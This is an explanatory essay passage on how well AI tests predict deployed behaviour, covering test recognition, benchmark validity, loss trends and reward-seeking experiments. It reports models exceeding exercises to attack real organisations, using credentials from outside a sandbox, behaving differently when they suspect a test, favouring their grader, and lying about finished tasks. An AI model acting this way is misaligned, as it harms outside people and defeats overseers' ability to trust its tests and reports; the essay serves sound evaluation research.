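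So the rate of suspicion matters less than its effect on behaviour. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic reported little about this effect and gave neither its size nor its direction.

It is not always obvious in which direction a model's behaviour in tests will differ from its behaviour in use. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it tried to attack outsiders through software they relied on.

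Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, ran simulated versions of the exercise to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. In this case the belief that it was in a test went along with worse behaviour, so such suspicion doesn't always make a model look better. The belief doesn't fully excuse the model, because it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation.

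Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. A November 2026 Help Net Security article reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a computer environment meant to be sealed off, in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Training may have made the newer model safer, or the newer model may have recognised more of the tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed in October about which of these explained why models released after Mythos 5 behaved better. As with the spinach, more results of the same kind would fit both explanations.

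Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that such ratings are matters of judgement, because no fixed rule connects the test results to the rating.

Test recognition is a kind of statistical leakage, since the model has information in testing that it would not have in real use. Ordinary leakage is easier to repair. For example, a researcher who discovers that a sepsis model takes antibiotics as an input can delete that column. But the signs of a test may be spread throughout the scenario, and a model is likely to get better at detecting them as its general abilities improve. A language model's training may also have rewarded it for pleasing whoever grades it, whereas the sepsis model gained nothing from its inflated score.

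### What a score stands for

*Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is named after. A test of honesty that uses invented conversations may mostly measure how a model handles invented conversations. Nobody can observe a model's honesty directly, so it is hard to tell how inaccurate such a score is. A model's usefulness is easier to check because people can look at its work.

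OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie for first place on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test in which Epoch gave these and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six met the standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

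One reason for the gap is that an index averages over different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give two more reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*: benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

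Real work also varies. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks that specialists had helped to write, in fields such as chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. Epoch's result shows that the index is a poor guide to Epoch's own work, which is mostly research and communication, but it doesn't establish which model is more useful in general.

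In SWE-bench Verified, a popular software benchmark, an AI agent tries to fix a real bug and gets credit if the corrected program passes automatic tests. METR asked people who maintain such programs to review the fixes, and they would have rejected about half of those that passed, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*.

The first Epic sepsis alert had the same weakness, because it learned to predict when doctors would act rather than when patients fell ill. Epic could improve it by adopting a clinical definition of sepsis, but safety testers have no agreed definition to adopt. A maintainer can judge a fix by reading it, but nobody can tell from a polite answer whether the same model would deceive its user in another situation. Epoch's 17 points concern usefulness and can't be applied to safety, but they show that two models with the same score can perform very differently on a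 task the score was supposed to predict.

### When the trend breaks

Developers also use past results to anticipate what the next model will be like. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of loss in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code.

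METR fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token had been growing by 2% a year and was now growing by 17%. Extending the old line through 2026 would have badly underestimated the newest models.

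The break doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to data and computation, not to time. A forecaster predicting the loss in a given year must also guess how much computation companies will buy and how much their methods will improve. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

The steep line may have a fairly ordinary explanation. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum comment, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released two years of research progress at once. The comment argues that METR should have treated this as the default hypothesis. If the comment is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be as risky as extending the old one was.

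Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve, counts this among the drawbacks of relying on loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and the later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

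A break in 2026 appears in some measures but not others. METR noted on December 5 that the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two indices of capability, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of an acceleration in three out of four measures of capability. Epoch attributed the acceleration to models that reason at length before answering. It chose between trend lines by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to, which is a sensible use of a held-out test but can't reveal future changes in the trend.

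How well loss predicts ability matters for safety because companies may soon make decisions based on loss. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but, according to Lorica's summary, thought a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. If they did, the old relation between loss and ability would weaken because people had started to rely on it.

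When swine flu arrived in 2009, the conditions in which Google Flu Trends operated changed without warning. An AI developer causes the change by building a new model, and can measure its loss and rerun all the other tests before anyone outside uses it. Plans made in advance are still a risk, such as safeguards designed on the assumption that the new model will be only slightly better. Carrying forward the previous model's results is like forecasting flu by repeating last week's figure, which works well except when the figure jumps.

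### Experiments on the model itself

Google's engineers could not replay the winter of 2012–13 without the news coverage to see whether people would have searched less. AI testers can do the equivalent by rerunning a model with one detail changed, or by retraining a copy and comparing it with the original. Järviniemi and colleagues could recreate and vary the July incident, so they did not have to argue from a single record.

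In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of a model sided more with their grader. Their behavioural experiment starts from a hypothesis about what goes on inside the model. If a model is seeking reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers one style of code, and the model starts writing in that style. It may be seeking reward, but it may also have concluded that its users want that style and be trying to help them.

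Højmark and colleagues separated the two by using invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer another. In a hypothetical example, one copy of a model learns that the grader likes style A and users like style B, while a second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses style A in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the model leans towards the grader's preference, whichever style it preferred at the start. The actual experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

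The experiment doesn't require mapping the network or asking the model about its motives. The researchers think a similar design could measure other tendencies that are normally obscured when a model recognises a test, because they change the model's beliefs during training and not in the test itself. Such a design might help with the dispute between AISI and Anthropic, which is also about two explanations for the same good behaviour.

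These experiments are also limited because training a copy of a model on invented documents changes it, so it is no longer quite the model the public will use. Another limit is that the method finds only what researchers thought to look for. Højmark and colleagues could design their test because they already had a theory, in the broad sense, of how reward-seeking would appear. Without that idea, a thousand varied tests might have produced plenty of data on coding style and none on graders.

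### Forecasts registered before release

Comparing the two views directly would require forecasts made before a model's release. One team could study only the model's behaviour, and another could also examine its internals. Each would estimate how likely various incidents are during the first three months of use, such as the model deleting a customer's files without permission or lying about having finished a task. An outside body would keep the forecasts, count the incidents and score both teams.

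A common scoring rule is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one team gives an incident a 90% chance and the other gives it 40%, they score 0.01 and 0.36 if it happens, and 0.81 and 0.16 if it doesn't. One incident proves little, but twenty kinds of incident over ten releases would give each team 200 forecasts.

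The history of Google Flu Trends is a reason to add a third entrant, which would predict that whatever happened with the previous model will happen again. If neither team beat it, their tests and probes would add no predictive information beyond the company's own incident log. The forecasts would also have to be about the final version of the model, because a developer who fixes a problem after seeing a forecast makes that forecast wrong.

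Counting the incidents would be difficult. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests that also had internet access, and a fourth case was found among these in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases of similar severity. A forecast of four incidents would therefore have been marked wrong in July but right by September. Another concern is that the reviewer was also a Claude model, which might overlook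 the same things as the models it was reviewing.

Such a contest also could not score forecasts of catastrophes, because we hope none will happen. A team could forecast deleted files and false reports very accurately and still be wrong about whether a model would resist its developers' control. To trust the team's judgement on that question, people would have to assume that the rare danger has the same causes as the common faults, or that it would show up in the same tests. 200 scored forecasts about the common faults could not confirm either assumption.
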